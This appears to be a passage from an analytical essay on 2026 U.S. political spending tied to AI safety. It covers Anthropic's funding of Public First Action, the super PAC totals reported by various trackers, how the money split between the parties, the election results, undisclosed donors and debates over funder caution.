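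Most of the conservatives who stopped the moratorium would probably have opposed it even without an AI safety movement. They had their own donors and audiences, and their motives predated the dispute over AI. Good Ventures' caution seems to have done little to limit advocates' reach, if reach means getting conservatives to listen on whether states may regulate AI.

However, a senator who votes to protect Tennessee's musicians has not committed to testing whether models can help with biological weapons. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to Gage, who saw left-wing and right-wing populists on the same side. But people who object to a data center for its noise or power use may have no opinion about losing control of AI.

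Some conservatives took up catastrophic risk soon after the Senate vote. In October 2025, less than four months later, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Humans First letter called for approval of powerful models before release, similar to what the Center for AI Policy had proposed to Congress in 2024. People or organizations from the AI safety field were behind both efforts. This supports the view that outreach can put catastrophic risk on a conservative agenda and could have started earlier. But AI systems also improved a great deal that year, and Bannon had been warning his audience about AI and jobs since at least early 2025, so he might have signed without much persuasion.

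Good Ventures' two grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, Tallinn's later one and the Future of Life Institute's grant to the Institute for Family Studies total about $2.3 million, less than a quarter of the cost of the advertising campaign for preemption. One willing donor could have paid for a new conservative group, and by 2025 at least two donors were funding conservatives. If Good Ventures' reluctance did damage, it was probably earlier, in 2024 and the first months of 2025. Three of the six groups in the table appeared or registered to lobby only in 2025 or 2026. During the presidential campaign and the transition, when Trump's advisers were settling on light regulation, the Foundation for American Innovation was the only group in the table known to have AI safety money, and Good Ventures had just given it an exit grant.

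An earlier start might still have failed to persuade the White House, which 60 of Trump's own supporters failed to move in 2026. A conservative group that began with Good Ventures' money in 2023 would have had two years to get to know Republican offices before the moratorium fight, but its critics could have cited a current grant. Kremer could answer that she had never taken Moskovitz's money.

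## Election money from other donors in 2026

Good Ventures' reluctance would have done the most harm when the groups it turned down had few other funders to ask. By 2026 they had more, because Anthropic, some of its employees and other people worried about AI were giving tens of millions of dollars to politics without needing Moskovitz's approval. But this money could make up for the older funders' caution only where it paid for the same kind of work, and much of it paid for advertisements about candidates.

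### Public First and its donors

Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit that Anthropic helps fund, works with both parties. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that its network started to counter Leading the Future. Its three super PACs are Public First, which is nonpartisan, Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, run the partisan committees, according to *Citation Needed*, technology critic Molly White's newsletter.

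Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and later doubled the total. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Anthropic barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because Public First Action can spend Anthropic's money on staff, polling and lobbying and pass other donors' money to the super PACs.

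Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First says it spent more than $63 million to promote candidates (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). If none of Anthropic's $40 million could go to elections, the other $40 million would fall at least $23 million short of that spending. Donors may have given the difference directly to the super PACs or late in the campaign, or the $63 million may include issue advertising that the condition allows.

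Anthropic's employees also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, an average of more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. The median donor gave $6,500, and the three largest gave about a third of the total. Bores received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety law, received more than $110,000. Employees of Coefficient Giving also gave to these two candidates, so some people at the cautious funder were willing to support AI regulation in their own names.

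A person may give a candidate only $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections, but the campaign decides how to spend the money. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that outside spending can backfire because the candidate has no control over it.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals range from $48 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they measure different things. Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, tracks independent expenditures, which are payments for or against a candidate made without the campaign's involvement. Its *About This Tracker* explains that the figures come from federal filings by a chosen set of committees. By November 6, 2026, the total was $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from "pro-safety" committees and $27.9 million from "pro-innovation" ones.

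Gage thinks these labels hide an important difference. The "pro-safety" money came partly from Public First's network and partly from committees such as Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions and mainly wants to punish candidates who side with the AI industry.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that White's tracker found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In mid-October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported $48 million from AI safety groups and individual donors. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counted what AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it.

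| Count | Total | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | $72.3M | November 6 | Independent spending by selected AI super PACs on federal races |
| Stan, from White's tracker | $79M | November 5 | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| Sledge | $50.7M | October 29 | Public First's and Leading the Future's networks, primaries only |
| Curi | $48M | October 14 | The safety side only, including gifts from individuals |
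| NDTV Profit | Over $63M and at least $54M | After the election | Public First's own figure, and Leading the Future's spending |
| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180M | September 29 | Money given, on both sides |

Curi's figure is larger than the tracker's total for the safety side three weeks later, probably because it includes individuals' gifts to campaigns. The tracker covers only federal races, so it presumably excludes the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Transfers between committees also complicate the count. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. That money might count as Public First's spending, the other committee's, or both.

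Sources disagree on whether Leading the Future's side spent $3.2 million, $4.1 million or $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Some of the money came from a new committee in the last weeks of the campaign, so the lower figures may be incomplete.

In April, when Transformer's tracker put the safety side's spending at $11.7 million, the industry side had spent more than twice as much. By November the safety side had spent about 1.6 times as much as the industry side. Leading the Future may have caused some of that change. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he saw the group going after candidates and did not want politicians to be afraid to speak.

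### Which party got the money

By early July, Public First's network had spent $20.8 million, 75% of it supporting Democrats and 23% supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Most of the Democratic share went to supporting Bores. Sledge found that the Public First and Leading the Future networks together spent $21.3 million for and against him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million of that, so Public First probably spent around $13 million. That would leave less than $3 million for all other Democrats, compared with $4.7 million for Republicans.

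Outside one Manhattan primary, Public First had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats by July 2026. The $4.7 million it spent on Republicans was about twice the $2.3 million that older AI safety donors are known to have given two conservative policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Family Studies, over three years.

Other committees on the same side were attacking Republicans. *Newsweek* found before the election that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million against Republican candidates and less than $1 million against Democrats, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion about AI and that Democrats should step in boldly. A Republican who heard about "AI safety money" in 2026 could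 easily have associated it with attacks on his party, regardless of what Defending Our Values was doing.

The Republicans Public First supported did badly in November. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit, and at least four of the seven who lost were Republicans. Gage lists Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida among the losers. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, but he was also helped by the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. The Democrats who won with Public First's support included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had championed Colorado's AI law. Singer lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary, so the two networks did not split neatly along party lines.

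It was a bad year for the whole Republican Party, so these results don't show that voters rejected Republicans because they had safety money. Stan reported that in the closest races, which *Fortune* tallied, most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost.

### Safe races and competitive ones

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The 92% success rate that Fairshake had claimed was therefore misleading, because it mostly reflected races its candidates were already expected to win. White also found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races backed losing candidates.

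Leading the Future's record looks weaker when safe seats are separated from competitive races. Its candidates won 41 of 48 races, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First's, but it spent most of its general election money on safe seats, and its candidates lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. A group can raise its win rate by backing safe candidates, who may be grateful for the money but don't need it to win.

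The November election is also a poor test of what either network's money achieved. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, while most went to primaries. Public First had supported candidates in 11 primaries by the summer, and only Bores had lost, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. Its money may have mattered most for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly beat a progressive challenger after Public First spent more than $1.6 million to support her (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). After winning, she promised to demand federal transparency rules for AI.

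The Bores race cost more, but its result decided less about AI policy. Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety, and after the election he promised to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores (Fortune (2026)). A victory for Public First would therefore have changed who held the seat more than the holder's views on AI.

It is harder to tell whether the money made Republicans more willing to listen to AI safety advocates. The networks' advertisements were often too generic to persuade anyone about AI. One for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted President Trump's praise of her, according to the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026). Maloy has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks, which is close to what safety advocates want, but Public First may have supported her because she already cared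 about the subject.

Candidates don't always agree with the groups that support them. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favor of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about transparency claimed that Public First, on the safety side, had paid for Trump-aligned Republicans with no real commitment to AI safety.

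### Donors who kept their names private

At least $5.5 million of the money in Public First's super PACs came from unidentified donors. Transformer inferred this in the spring of 2026 because Public First Action had passed that sum to the super PACs, and its only known donor, Anthropic, had ruled out using its gift for elections. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. The $5.5 million covers only the early part of the campaign. By the autumn, donors other than Anthropic had given the nonprofit about $40 million for all purposes.

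Some of these donors may have been practicing a milder form of reputational caution, giving through a nonprofit to hide their connection to the work instead of declining to fund it. This would explain how money could keep growing while the fear of association remained. But donors might also want privacy to avoid trouble at work or appeals from other groups, and nobody knows how many of Public First Action's donors came from the circle that had long funded AI safety.

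Several people with links to that circle gave openly. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Public First's super PACs $500,000, Amodei gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave to both the Republican and the Democratic committee. These gifts suggest that some people were much less worried about association than Good Ventures had been. They also had less to protect, since an individual donor has no other grantees who might suffer from the publicity. The public lists probably make the donors look less controversial than they are, because people whose names would cause the most trouble have the most reason to give through the nonprofit.

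Transformer found the secrecy ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It noted that Leading the Future's super PAC disclosed all its donors. Leading the Future also funded Build American AI, a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, but the nonprofit was not its main way of influencing elections.

Cohen replied that Public First Action's arrangement "seems pretty standard". Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, told the *Los Angeles Times* that undisclosed giving in general "has become very normalized now". The practice is common, but it is a bigger liability for a group that asks AI companies to disclose their risks, because opponents can point to the contradiction without naming any donors.

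Even donors who give openly may become known only after a vote. Committees must usually report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but they report most donations weeks or months later. In early July, federal filings showed that Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million but raised only $9.2 million, according to Citation Needed.

### Leicht's argument

Leicht thinks the field isn't ready for the money it is about to get. He expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and some will want to spend the money on AI policy. Only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington have the staff and contacts to use large sums, and most of them follow similar tactics. New donors could give those groups more than they can use well, or give nothing. Groups that get early money also build a record that attracts more, which keeps the field narrow.

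He also fears a backlash, because large sums that move through a few visible channels give opponents something to organize against. He says high-profile industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. He proposes a wider range of organizations with different politics, so that donors don't have to fund whichever candidate or policy is available.

The 2026 results best support the backlash argument about the industry's money. OpenAI's president withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after the company's employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The safety side's spending drew less hostility, though Bores's opponents called him beholden to billionaires. Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic and advocates with ties to effective altruism, but Curi does not attribute those attacks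 to campaign spending.

Leicht's fear that candidates would stay silent looks too pessimistic, at least for Democrats. Dozens of them won on anti-tech platforms, NDTV Profit reported, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of human extinction on election night. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote. Visible spending did not stop candidates from raising the subject, although much of the attention went to data centers and jobs.

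His point about too few organizations holds up better. Carson had said that Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races, but it supported 17 congressional candidates, and Bores received about $15 million of the $63 million. Public First may have run short of suitable candidates or decided that a bad year for Republicans was the wrong time to expand. New committees gave donors more groups to fund, but few of them could talk to conservatives. The most active were Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which is led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and another political organizer.

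The new money also came too late for some of the older groups. The Center for AI Policy, which had needed $1.6 million a year to stay open, closed in 2025, before Anthropic made a first gift more than 12 times that size. That gift could not be spent on federal elections, so it was available for the lobbying and persuasion that Good Ventures had been slow to support. But it went to a single organization, and a conservative group that accepted a share would have had to defend Anthropic to a White House whose allies were attacking the company. The AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and Humans First have not named their current funders, so some of this money may have reached them without outsiders knowing.
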